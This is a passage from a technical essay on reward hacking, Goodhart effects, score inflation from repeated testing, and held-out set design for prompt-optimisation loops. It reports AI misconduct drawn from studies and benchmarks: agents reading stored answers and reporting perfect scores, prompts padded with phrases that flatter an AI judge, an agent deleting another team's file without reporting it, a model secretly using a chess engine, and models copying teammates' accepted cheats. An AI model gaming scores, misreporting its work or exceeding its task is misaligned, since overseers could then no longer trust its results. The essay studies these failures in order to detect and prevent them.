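| Fault the crew recorded as a fault-free hour | Labels | No clear match | No clear match |
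| Filter that discards difficult hours | Evaluator's code | Causal | Evaluator |
| Stock phrases that please an AI judge | Judge's tastes | Causal or adversarial | Feature or evaluator |
| Agent that finds the answers | Access | Causal or adversarial | Environment |

One disagreement is over what counts as an adversary. A prompt optimiser that finds stock phrases has no goal except the score, so it isn't obviously an adversary in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, although its effect is much the same. Wrong labels don't fit well in either of the other schemes. They are a kind of error in the score, but the regressional model assumes random error, and an alarm's blind spot biases the labels in the same direction every time.

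The order of the levels is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues describe them as an escalation that comes with greater ability and stronger optimisation, which may be true of language models in training but isn't true of tuning loops in general. It takes no ability to produce an alarm that always sounds, yet such an alarm belongs on the representation level, above the stock phrases. GenProg, a fairly simple evolutionary search with no understanding of what it was editing, once deleted the file containing the expected output, so a program that printed nothing passed the test. This was an environment-level exploit. People running a loop should therefore check what it can reach, however simple the optimiser is.

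### What "hackable" means formally

The definition by Skalse and colleagues concerns a set of possible systems, or "policies". Let G(π) be the expected value of the true measure for policy π and S(π) the expected value of the stand-in. The two measures are *hackable* on the set if it contains two policies, π and π′, such that:

S(π′) > S(π) and G(π′) < G(π)

If no such pair exists, the measures are unhackable. Ties are allowed.

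Whether a score is hackable therefore depends on the alternatives. Take the pump's four thresholds and use balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, as the score:

| Threshold | Balanced accuracy | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.922 | $21,000 |
| 0.70 | 0.884 | $53,000 |
| 0 (always sounds) | 0.5 | $95,000 |
| 1 (never sounds) | 0.5 | $250,000 |

Among these four settings, no switch that raises balanced accuracy also raises the bill, so balanced accuracy is unhackable. Adding a fifth setting, a threshold of 0.60, makes it hackable. That threshold catches 46 faults and gives 60 false alarms. Its balanced accuracy is 0.928, the highest of the five, but its bill is $26,000.

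Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their main theorem applies if the set of policies contains an *open set*, which roughly means that some policy's behaviour can be changed slightly in every direction without leaving the set. On such a set, two measures are unhackable only if they rank all policies in exactly the same order or if one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

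The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy ends up in each situation, with the reward there as the weight. Given two such sums with different weights, some small change in those frequencies will raise one and lower the other, unless one sum is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. In an open set of policies, that change is available.

The pump makes this concrete. If the false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free hours in which the alarm sounds, then:

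bill = $250,000 × (1 − recall) + $95,000 × false-alarm rate

The bill weighs recall about 2.6 times as heavily as the false-alarm rate, while balanced accuracy weighs them equally. If the engineers could adjust the two rates freely, they could always trade a little recall for a slightly larger cut in the false-alarm rate, which would raise both balanced accuracy and the bill. A weighted sum of the two rates would prevent this only if it used the same 2.6 to 1 ratio, which would make it equivalent to the bill in different units.

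The theorem rules out a simplified score that is safe against every system a flexible optimiser could produce. It doesn't show that a particular loop will find a harmful change. It also doesn't show that the harm will be large, because its definition of hacking counts an extra dollar on the bill the same as an extra $200,000. A hackable score can still be useful. Accuracy is hackable in the pump example, but going from an alarm that always sounds to a threshold of 0.70 raises accuracy and lowers the bill. The theorem doesn't cover a search over a few fixed thresholds, for which Skalse and colleagues show that non-trivial unhackable scores exist. It also doesn't apply directly to F1, because F1 isn't a sum of rewards for individual hours.

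The formal definition of hacking excludes some of what engineers would call gaming. If stock phrases raise a judge's rating but leave the quality of the work unchanged, they don't count as hacking, because the true reward hasn't fallen. Wang and colleagues summarise the definition as optimisation of a proxy that lowers the true reward, but the definition doesn't involve optimisation. It requires only that a harmful pair exists, whether or not anyone finds it.

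### A field report from ten suites

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of such failures, based on several months of running prompt-rewriting loops in production. Nine of the ten suites contained legal and commercial documents, and the tenth contained software to be rated for quality. Wahi reports eleven kinds of failure, although the paper labels twelve, and groups them into four classes: bias in the judge, faults in the metric and the code around it, errors in the reference labels, and reward hacking. The first three classes are defects that exist before any tuning. The reward hacking class covers how the loops and agents exploited such defects, and also includes a case of overfitting.

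In an early prototype, an AI judge rated software from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. The loop measured progress by mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's ratings and the experts'. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. Without criteria, the judge produced loose prose with no ratings. The parser that extracts ratings then failed, and the evaluator silently substituted a 3 for every rating. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the placeholder prompt as the best version so far.

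A constant 3 does well on this measure because it is never more than two points off. Suppose the experts rate three programs 2, 3 and 4. A constant 3 has an average error of 0.67, while a generous judge who rates them 4, 4 and 5 has an average error of 1.33. Wahi's original judge was also too generous, and its average error of 0.96 was worse than that of a constant 3. Testing a constant 3 on the evaluator before tuning would have shown this. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the gutted prompt, but the paper's table of automatic rejections also counts the incident.

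Other faults in the evaluator penalised good work. One new prompt asked for a list, but the scoring script expected a different structure, so correct answers crashed the script and could receive 0%. Another suite required an agent's quotation to overlap with the reference passage by at least 50%, where overlap is the number of different words they share divided by the number of different words in the two combined. If the reference has 60 different words and the agent quotes only the 25 that matter, the overlap is 42% and the agent fails. A loop will drop good versions that trigger such errors, which are easy to dismiss as strict scoring.

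A wrong label did more lasting damage. A program that converted reviewers' comments into labels marked a clause as compliant whenever the comment lacked a particular piece of text, even if the reviewer had described a violation. As a result, the suite listed an agreement without mandatory tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly flagged the omission, the evaluator counted this as a false alarm, and the optimiser removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt. In a one-off evaluation, the bad label would have caused one scoring error, but in the loop it led to an agent that no longer checked for tax clauses.

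The AI judges had consistent preferences. One gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness although it never released memory and would eventually crash, while the human expert gave it 1. Another failed an agent because it flagged an illegal 36-month contract term rather than a stray semicolon. Rewording the rubric didn't help much. The software judge matched the reference rating exactly on 25 of 54 programs at the start, and on 23 to 25 over four rounds of changes. Wahi then left the rubric alone and required the judge to write its reasons before its rating, which raised agreement from 23 to 28. That is only three more than at the start, and it comes from a single run, so it needs repeating.

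The earlier case in which stock phrases raised a pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% also comes from Wahi's report. The optimiser found by trial which words the judge favoured, and its new prompt made the agent open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The exact size of the jump is uncertain because the two rates probably come from different subsets of cases. No set of fewer than 65 cases can produce both percentages, and the compliance suites where Wahi used this judge had fewer than 20 cases each.

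The overfitting case is harder to interpret. Wahi tuned the software judge on 15 programs until it agreed with the reference on 80% of them, but it agreed on only 51.9% of all 54. If it kept its 12 matches among the 15, it agreed on just 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Part of that drop is surely overfitting. But senior engineers rated only the 15, and another AI model produced the reference ratings for the other 39, so the judge was also being compared with a different rater. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the tuning set, giving it as ten cases in one passage.

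In early runs without isolation, agents found stored answers for six suites and reported 100% on all of them. Honest runs on those suites scored between 35.3% and 88.9%, including 68.1% on a suite of 47 contract cases. An authoring mistake in that suite revealed the leak. One case required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no sensible reading of the contract would support, and the agents with access to the answers passed it. Wahi later planted such cases on purpose, as one of several safeguards.

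Wahi concludes that an optimiser exploits an evaluator's errors rather than averaging them out. The stock phrases are the best evidence for this, because the loop found that weakness itself. The report can't show how often such failures happen, since Wahi recorded them as they came up, used one family of models and worked mostly with small suites.

### How often current models cheat

The best current source for reward-hacking rates across many models is *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The company keeps the test items private to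 keep them out of training data.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These are nine of the 20 models tested. The four models with openly available weights had rates between 16.6% and 44.1%. Differences between neighbours in the table mean little, because the confidence intervals are wide. The one for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. In a scenario with a single variant, one cheating run out of five adds 0.8 points to the average, which equals GPT-6.2 Astra's entire score. The gap between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

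The benchmark counts several things as cheating, including tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report the deletion. That agent exploited what the instruction left out, so its failure is closer to the boat's than to tampering. Because the average combines all these kinds of cheating, an engineer can't use it to tell which kind a given model is prone to.

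Cheating rates in other tests differ widely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to review the full record of each run in its cybersecurity tests. It regards its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives AISI's figures for five models. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%. Models that broke the rules didn't always admit it when AISI asked. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, according to METR figures that Rogero cites.

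The wording of the task can matter as much as the choice of model. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own reasoning. In five further attempts, the model never used the engine and lost every game. Five attempts are few, but the contrast suggests that some apparent cheating comes from ambiguous instructions. The rule against shortcuts that Prasad and colleagues tried had much less effect, so clearer wording won't always solve the problem.

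Seeing earlier attempts can also lead an agent to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see what their teammates had submitted. When that record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Many tuning loops give an agent the log of all previous attempts, so it can still learn a cheat that the engineers have caught and discarded.

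## How many tries inflate the best score

A loop can report too high a score without any cheating. Every score on a finite suite contains some luck, and a loop that keeps the highest of many scores tends to keep a lucky one. The size of this error depends on how many versions are tried, how large the suite is, and whether each new version uses the earlier scores.

### A hundred equally good versions

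Suppose a prompt optimiser scores 100 versions of a prompt on a suite of 100 cases. Each version would pass 70% of cases in the long run, and the versions fail independently of one another. The best score will be about 81%, even though no version is better than any other.

The standard error of a pass rate p on n cases, which measures how much the score varies by luck, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 70% pass rate on 100 cases, that is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard errors above the mean, so the expected best score is 70 + 2.51 × 4.6 = 81.5%. An exact calculation with whole numbers of passes gives 81.1%, because the bell curve slightly overestimates the upper tail.

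The same calculation gives the expected best score for other searches, always with a true pass rate of 70%:

| Versions tried | Lead of the best, in standard errors | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 77.1% | 72.2% | 70.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 81.5% | 73.6% | 71.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 84.9% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 87.7% | 75.6% | 71.8% |

The inflation grows very slowly with the number of tries k, roughly as √(2 ln k). On 100 cases, the first ten tries add seven points to the best score, and the next 9,990 add fewer than eleven. The size of the suite matters much more, since using a hundred times as many cases cuts the inflation to a tenth.

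### Versions that fail the same cases

The versions people compare in practice are rarely independent. Two prompts that differ by one sentence will fail mostly the same cases, so luck raises or lowers both scores together, and picking the higher one inflates the score less.

This effect is easy to calculate for versions with the same true pass rate p. Let A be the share of cases on which two versions agree, meaning that both pass or both fail. Their scores can differ only through the other cases, so the variance of the difference is (1 − A)/n. For independent versions it would be 2p(1 − p)/n. If every pair of versions agrees equally often, the inflation therefore shrinks by a factor of:

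√((1 − A)/(2p(1 − p)))

If the 100 prompts agree on 95% of cases, the factor is 0.35 and the expected best score drops from about 81% to 74%.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured agreement among 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Pairs of models agreed on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. By the formula above, that cuts the inflation by a bit more than a third. The paper also examined an automated search over network designs for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images. Twenty randomly chosen designs agreed on 97.5% of images, but their accuracy averaged 96.8%, so they would have agreed on about 94% if their errors had been independent. The reduction in inflation is therefore about the same as on ImageNet.

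Thresholds are an extreme case of tries that are not independent. The pump suite has 1,000 readings, so a search over 10,000 thresholds can produce at most 1,001 different patterns of alarms, and neighbouring patterns usually differ in a single reading. Counting this as 10,000 independent tries would greatly overstate how much luck inflates the best score.

Similarity doesn't help if the whole suite happens to be easy, because all the scores are then too high and will fall on new cases.

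### Rare faults and the winner's curse

The calculation so far assumes that every version's score is equally noisy. When faults are rare, F1 scores are much noisier at some thresholds than at others, and a search tends to pick the noisier thresholds. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse, after the auction bidder who wins by overestimating an item's value the most.

Their example is a classifier whose outputs are pure noise. As the earlier proof showed, flagging everything then gives the highest expected F1, 2b/(1 + b) at base rate b. Now consider the opposite extreme, a threshold so high that it flags only the single highest output. With probability b, that one case is a true positive. The F1 is then about 2/(2 + bn), which beats flagging everything whenever:

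n < (1 − b)/b²

This means fewer than 380 cases at a base rate of 5%, fewer than 9,900 at 1%, and fewer than about a million at 0.1%. Multiplying by b gives the number of true positives the suite needs to get past this point, which is 19 at 5%, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%. So engineers need more examples of rarer faults, though they are likely to have fewer.

A probability of b may sound too small to worry about, but the search also considers thresholds that flag the top two outputs, the top three and so on. Take a dead sensor, a base rate of 0.1% and 100,000 hours that include 100 faults. An alarm that catches even one fault has a higher F1 than one that always sounds, provided that it sounds in no more than 900 hours. The chance that the 900 highest readings include at least one fault is 59%. More often than not, then, the loop will choose an alarm that almost never sounds, when the theory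 recommends one that always does. (Neither is any use, of course.)

Lipton and colleagues simulated this with a million cases per run and 10,000 runs for each base rate. As the base rate fell, the chosen threshold moved from flagging nearly everything to nearly nothing. This happened because the F1 of an alarm that always sounds depends on every fault in the suite and hardly varies, while the F1 of a very high threshold depends on one or two lucky hours. Accuracy doesn't have this problem, because for a fixed set of thresholds, the chance of picking the wrong one by accuracy shrinks exponentially with the number of cases, whatever the base rate.

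The simulation covers only a useless classifier. Lipton and colleagues write that the same ideas hold more generally, and they very likely do, but a good sensor leaves less room for the error. The pump has 50 faults, well above 19, at a base rate of 5%.

### When each try depends on the last

Unlike a grid search, an evolutionary search or an AI agent uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. This *adaptive* use of a suite can inflate the best score far more.

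*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, examines how many cases are needed to answer a series of queries about the data. A query is any question whose answer is an average, such as "what share of cases does this version pass?" If the analyst fixes all the queries beforehand, the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. If each query depends on earlier answers and the analyst sees the plain averages, it grows in proportion to the number of queries.

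For k versions fixed in advance and scored on n cases, a standard inequality says the probability that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). By this bound, engineers who want a 95% chance that every score is within five points of the truth need about 1,660 cases for 100 versions and about 2,580 for 10,000. With adaptive tries, the safe approach is to collect a fresh sample for every version, but that takes 166,000 cases for 100 versions and nearly 26 million for 10,000.

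The logarithm still applies in the adaptive case, but to all the versions the loop could have tried, not only those it did. A suite of n cases can return n + 1 different scores, and each score may lead to a different next version. Mania and colleagues point out that after k rounds the number of possible versions can therefore be as high as (n + 1)^(k − 1). The logarithm of that number is (k − 1) × ln(n + 1), which grows linearly with k.

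Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the effect on data with nothing to find. They generated 10,000 random attributes for each case and assigned the labels by coin flip, then split the data into a training set and a held-out set of 10,000 cases each. A simulated analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined them into a classifier. With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on both sets. Its true accuracy was 50%. The held-out set gave no warning because the analyst had used it to choose the attributes. (Routing the queries through Thresholdout, a filter that the researchers designed for held-out data, prevented this.)

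Nobody in this experiment copied an answer, but Prasad and colleagues count repeated querying of the same held-out set as one way test information reaches a model. Other ways include near-duplicate cases and cases from a shared source that end up on both sides of a split.

### Beating a leaderboard with coin flips

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how much information the scores alone can leak. It targets machine-learning competitions in which entrants submit a list of predicted labels and see only their score on a public leaderboard. In a slightly stronger version, the attack works like this:

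1. Submit k lists of random yes-or-no guesses and record each score.
2. Reverse every list that scored below half, so that each yes becomes a no and each no a yes.
3. For each case, take the majority vote of all the lists and submit the result.

With 1,000 labels that are themselves coin flips and 1,000 random lists, the final submission can be expected to score about 79%.

The calculation takes only a few lines. The number of correct guesses in a random list has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2. After the reversals every list is at or above half, and the average distance of a bell curve from its mean is 0.80 standard deviations, so the average list is correct on a share of labels equal to:

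1/2 + 0.40/√n

For n = 1,000 that is 51.3%, an edge so small that no single list is worth anything. But the vote on each label combines k lists that are all slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The number of correct votes has a mean of k × (1/2 + 0.40/√n) and a standard deviation of about √k/2. The majority is therefore right with probability:

Φ(0.80 × √(k/n))

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. With k = n, this is Φ(0.80), or 79%.

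The best single list out of 1,000 would have scored only about 55%. The large inflation comes from the final step, which combines information from the earlier scores. Blum and Hardt's version drops the lists that scored below half instead of reversing them, which by the same reasoning would give about 71%. They prove that its bias is at least of the order of √(k/n). In their experiment, the final submission got a strongly inflated score on the standard leaderboard, which used 4,000 public labels, but did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

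A loop that combines whatever did well earlier is doing something similar to submitting random guesses, though no engineer would do that on purpose. Mania and colleagues compare the random-guess strategy to selectively merging models. Another example would be a prompt optimiser that collects the sentences added in every version that scored above average. If those sentences have no real effect, each was selected by luck, and the combined prompt will fit the suite better than any of the versions it came from.

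### How much of the lead is real

Versions usually do differ in quality, so part of a high score is deserved. In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, that part is Q/(Q + E) of the lead, where Q is the variance of the true pass rates and E that of the errors. The derivation starts from a version with score s. If the true rates follow a bell curve around a mean μ, and the errors an independent one around 0, the probability that this version's true rate is g is proportional to:

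exp(−(g − μ)²/2Q) × exp(−(s − g)²/2E)

The first factor reflects how common versions of quality g are, and the second how likely the error s − g is. The product is again a bell curve in g, so its mean is at its peak, where (g − μ)/Q = (s − g)/E. Solving for g gives:

expected true rate = μ + (s − μ) × Q/(Q + E)

The engineers can estimate everything in this formula from the loop's own log. Suppose that 100 versions average 70% on a suite of 100 cases and that their scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, a variance of 36. Sampling error accounts for 4.6², or 21, which leaves 15 for real differences. Only 15/36 of any lead is then real. The best score will be around 85%, and the expected true rate of that version is about 76%. If the standard deviation had been only 4.6 points, the log would contain no sign that the versions differed at all. (If the versions tend to fail the same cases,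 sampling error adds less to the spread, and the engineers should subtract (1 − A)/2n instead of p(1 − p)/n.)

When errors follow a bell curve, more tries widen the gap between the best score and the true rate, but the true rate keeps rising. By the same formula, 1,000 versions would give a best score of about 89% and a true rate of about 78%.

Heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, can reverse this. Suppose one version in 100, regardless of quality, triggers a fault in the evaluator and scores 100%. The table compares the winner's average true rate with and without the fault.

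| Versions tried | Chance that the winner triggered the fault | True rate, sound evaluator | True rate, faulty evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 73.8% | 73.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 76.3% | 72.3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 78.1% | 70.0% |

After 1,000 tries, the loop does no better than picking a version at random, and it reports a perfect score.

The same thing happens with smoother distributions. If large errors follow a power law, an error of 50 points is only slightly less likely than one of 45. The error factor in the formula is then almost the same for every plausible value of g, so a very high score is almost no evidence of quality, and the expected true rate falls back towards μ. This assumes that quality follows a bell curve. If a few versions are far better than the rest, an extreme score may be genuine.

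Sampling luck can't produce tails this heavy, because a pass rate on n cases is an average of n small contributions. Heavy tails usually come from the evaluator, so a larger test suite reduces sampling error but not evaluator error.

Wahi warns against assuming that every flawed score eventually does harm. An evaluator that adds the same bonus to every output scores them all wrongly but still ranks them correctly, so choosing among more candidates can't lower the expected quality. Research that Wahi cites finds that as selection gets stronger, quality can improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline immediately, or decline and then recover.

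### Why public benchmarks have held up

Two studies from 2019 found that a decade of competition on the same public test sets had inflated scores much less than it could have. In theory, that much adaptive reuse can make scores meaningless.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Overfitting to the old test sets does not seem to explain the drop, because the models kept almost exactly the same order, and the later ones, which had the most opportunity to adapt to the old sets, lost less. Gains from overfitting should have shrunk on the new sets, but each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10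 set.

Recht and colleagues think that the new images were harder. For ImageNet, they paid workers to pick out the images that matched each class. When they built a test set from the images that workers picked most often, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original. On the set that best matched the original's selection rates, it was 12 points lower than on the original. All the images were correctly labelled and came from the same pool, so a detail of the selection procedure changed average accuracy by 14 points.

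The study doesn't rule out every kind of overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the test set might have inflated all the models' scores by about the same amount, which would leave their ranking unchanged. A harder test set also leaves more room for improvement, which could hide a small loss from overfitting among the later models.

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison because it usually splits each test set at random, so both parts normally contain the same kind of cases. During the competition, entrants see only their score on one part, called the public score. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the scores on the two parts in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Where it found possible overfitting among the top submissions, the effect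 was typically less than one point of accuracy. In one competition with 24,532 submissions, the public scores of the top 10% were about one point too high.

Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had larger gaps. One had a split that wasn't random, and three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 cases. The fifth had about 4,000 cases, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum but note that a firm recommendation needs broader study.

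Several explanations are compatible with these results, and more than one is probably true.

The test sets were large. The most popular accuracy competition had 249,344 public test cases and 35,247 submissions. Even if all the submissions had been independent and equally good, the best score would have been only about 0.4 points too high. For ImageNet's 50,000 images, Mania and colleagues calculate that more than 257,000 models fixed in advance could be tested with a 95% probability that every score is within one point of the model's true accuracy.

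**The models were similar.** Accounting for their measured agreement raises that number about fourfold. It rises to about 100 million if we also assume that every model gets the easy images right and that the models fail independently on the rest. The independence assumption isn't exactly true of ImageNet models.

**Researchers used little of the information in the scores.** Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so random submissions set few records and reveal little. The worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of the square root. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether a model clearly beats the previous best in effect follow the same rule.

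The coin-flip attack works only if researchers can submit any pattern of labels. Recht and colleagues note that researchers could submit only models trained with standard methods on a fixed training set.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) finds that a test set with more classes is harder to overfit through repeated queries. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while a pass-or-fail suite has two.

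Recht and colleagues say their experiments give little reason to prefer the Ladder explanation to the one based on a limited choice of models. Neither protection applies to a loop in which an AI agent writes code and reads a full log of scores.

### Practising for the type of test

The ImageNet and Kaggle studies test whether a score holds up on new cases of the same kind. A score that does can still mislead readers about which system is better.

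*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 language models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report including exam-style material in early training. With the same training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

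The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on similar tasks, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between them shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero.

Memorised test questions could also have given the newer models an advantage, so the researchers varied the format. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer and older models did equally well. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points on the same questions. Conversely, the newer models' lead on MMLU almost disappeared when the researchers scored it by likelihood, which shows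 that these models had mainly learned how to answer multiple-choice questions.

This isn't overfitting in the sense used here, because the advantage would carry over to new multiple-choice questions. It isn't cheating either, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't propose to ban it. The newer models are better for a product that answers multiple-choice questions, but their scores are misleading as evidence that they know more. A prompt optimiser can cause the same confusion on a smaller scale if its new prompt mostly teaches the model the answer format that the suite expects. The engineers could check for this by adding the same formatting instructions to the old prompt and comparing the two again.

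The study covers only models from 2024 and earlier, and its causal interpretation depends on assumptions that the researchers set out separately. But they found the same pattern in 36 chat and instruction-following models.

### Choosing an estimate for a given loop

When the list of versions is fixed in advance, the best-of-k calculation applies, with a reduction for how similar the versions are. If 200 candidate prompts each have a true pass rate of 70% and are scored on 50 cases, the standard error of each score is 6.5 points. If the scores were independent, the best would lie about 2.75 standard errors above the mean, an inflation of 18 points. If the prompts agree on 90% of cases, the inflation is about 9 points, so a gain of 9 points in such a search is no evidence of improvement. On 10,000 cases, which is roughly the situation on Kaggle, the same search would inflate the best score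 by only 0.6 points. Wahi's software judge, by contrast, was tuned on 15 programs, and a single score on 15 cases has a standard error of 10 points or more.

The number of cases in these formulas should include only independent cases that affect the score. The pump suite has 1,000 hours, but recall depends on only 50 of them, which gives a standard error of 5.7 points at a recall of 80%. If those 50 hours came from six breakdowns, the effective number is closer to six, for the same reason that 4,000 recordings from seven people made a poor test set.

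In an adaptive loop, the number of tries it takes to inflate the best score depends on how much the optimiser can do with the scores. A search over one threshold can't fit arbitrary labels, however many values it tries. A loop that only keeps or drops each version uses little information from the scores, especially if a new version must beat the current best by a clear margin. An agent that reads every score, combines earlier attempts and can write any rules is much closer to the coin-flip attack, particularly on a small suite.

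No simple formula covers the cases in between, but the engineers can measure the inflation directly. They shuffle the labels at random, which leaves nothing to learn, and rerun the entire loop with the same budget. Any score above the trivial baseline is inflation. If an agent gets 62% on shuffled labels where guessing would get 50%, the search alone can add 12 points, so a similar gain on the real labels needs to be confirmed on cases the loop has never used.

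## Building and using a held-out set

Shuffling the labels shows how much a search can inflate a score, but the engineers still need a held-out set to get an uninflated score for the version they plan to accept. The set's value depends on how they separate it from the suite, how large it is, and how often anyone looks at the result.

### Choosing the split

The simplest method is to divide the cases at random. This guards against fitting the threshold to chance features of particular cases. If the loop chose a threshold of 0.7132 because of three chance readings, the held-out hours won't contain those three. But a random split is enough only if the cases are independent and future cases will resemble past ones, and the pump recordings may meet neither condition.

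Suppose the pump's 50 faulty hours came from six breakdowns. A random split would scatter the hours of each breakdown over both sides, so the engineers would test the alarm on breakdowns it had already been tuned on. Splitting by source prevents this by keeping each breakdown entirely on one side. If the alarm is meant for pumps that nobody has recorded yet, each pump should go entirely to one side. Near-duplicates, such as two rewordings of one customer's question, should also stay together, and a search for identical text won't find them.

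Splitting by time keeps the loop from using information that wouldn't have existed when the alarm had to work. If the crew replaced the sensor in June, a random split lets the loop tune on examples from after the change. The engineers can instead tune on the first nine months and hold out the last three, leaving out a few days in between so that no breakdown falls on both sides. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) used a similar split to study whether a subset of questions could stand in for a full benchmark of an AI agent. It calibrated its methods on the earlier of 574 past runs and tested them on the later ones, so the methods couldn't learn from runs made after the ones they were predicting. The most accurate method needed 200 questions, 38.5% of a full run, and was off by about one point on average.

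A fourth option is to hold out new settings, or new combinations of features that the suite tests one at a time. This catches systems that treat the suite's settings as special cases. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had AI models rewrite programs for graphics chips to run faster, without asking them to game the test. The loop timed each version on a few settings, such as particular input sizes, and Gallego then timed the winner once on a held-out setting. Of 53 winners that were at least 5% faster than the starting program on the measured settings, 16 lost the gain on the held-out one or gave wrong answers there. One was 8.14 times as fast as the starting program on the measured settings but slower than it on the held-out one, because the model had written a fast path for a value that all the measured settings shared.

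The held-out setting also has to be hard to guess. Three of the twelve task descriptions in one of Gallego's suites included it by mistake, and in all three cases at least one model wrote special code for it. When Gallego removed it from the descriptions and reran those tasks, the held-out speed in one case dropped from 2.31 to 0.68 times that of the starting program. Models can guess standard values even without a leak, so the more useful held-out sizes were unusual ones such as 192 and 1536, which caught programs tuned to powers of two.

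Engineers should make the split before the loop starts, and the system being tuned shouldn't write the cases. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), AI agents wrote their own tests and then used them to improve their work. Their scores rose by an average of 16.9 points on those tests, but by only 3.2 on the benchmark's held-out tests.

### How many cases to hold out

If nobody used the held-out set to choose the version, the standard error of its pass rate needs no correction for the search. The table gives this standard error for a true pass rate of 70%. The last column gives the standard error of the difference in pass rate between two versions that agree on 90% of cases.

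| Held-out cases | One score | Difference between two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 10.5 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 2,000 | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |

A held-out set as small as Wahi's compliance suites can reveal only severe overfitting, because a score of 70% on it is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%. With 400 cases, the range shrinks to about 65% to 75%.

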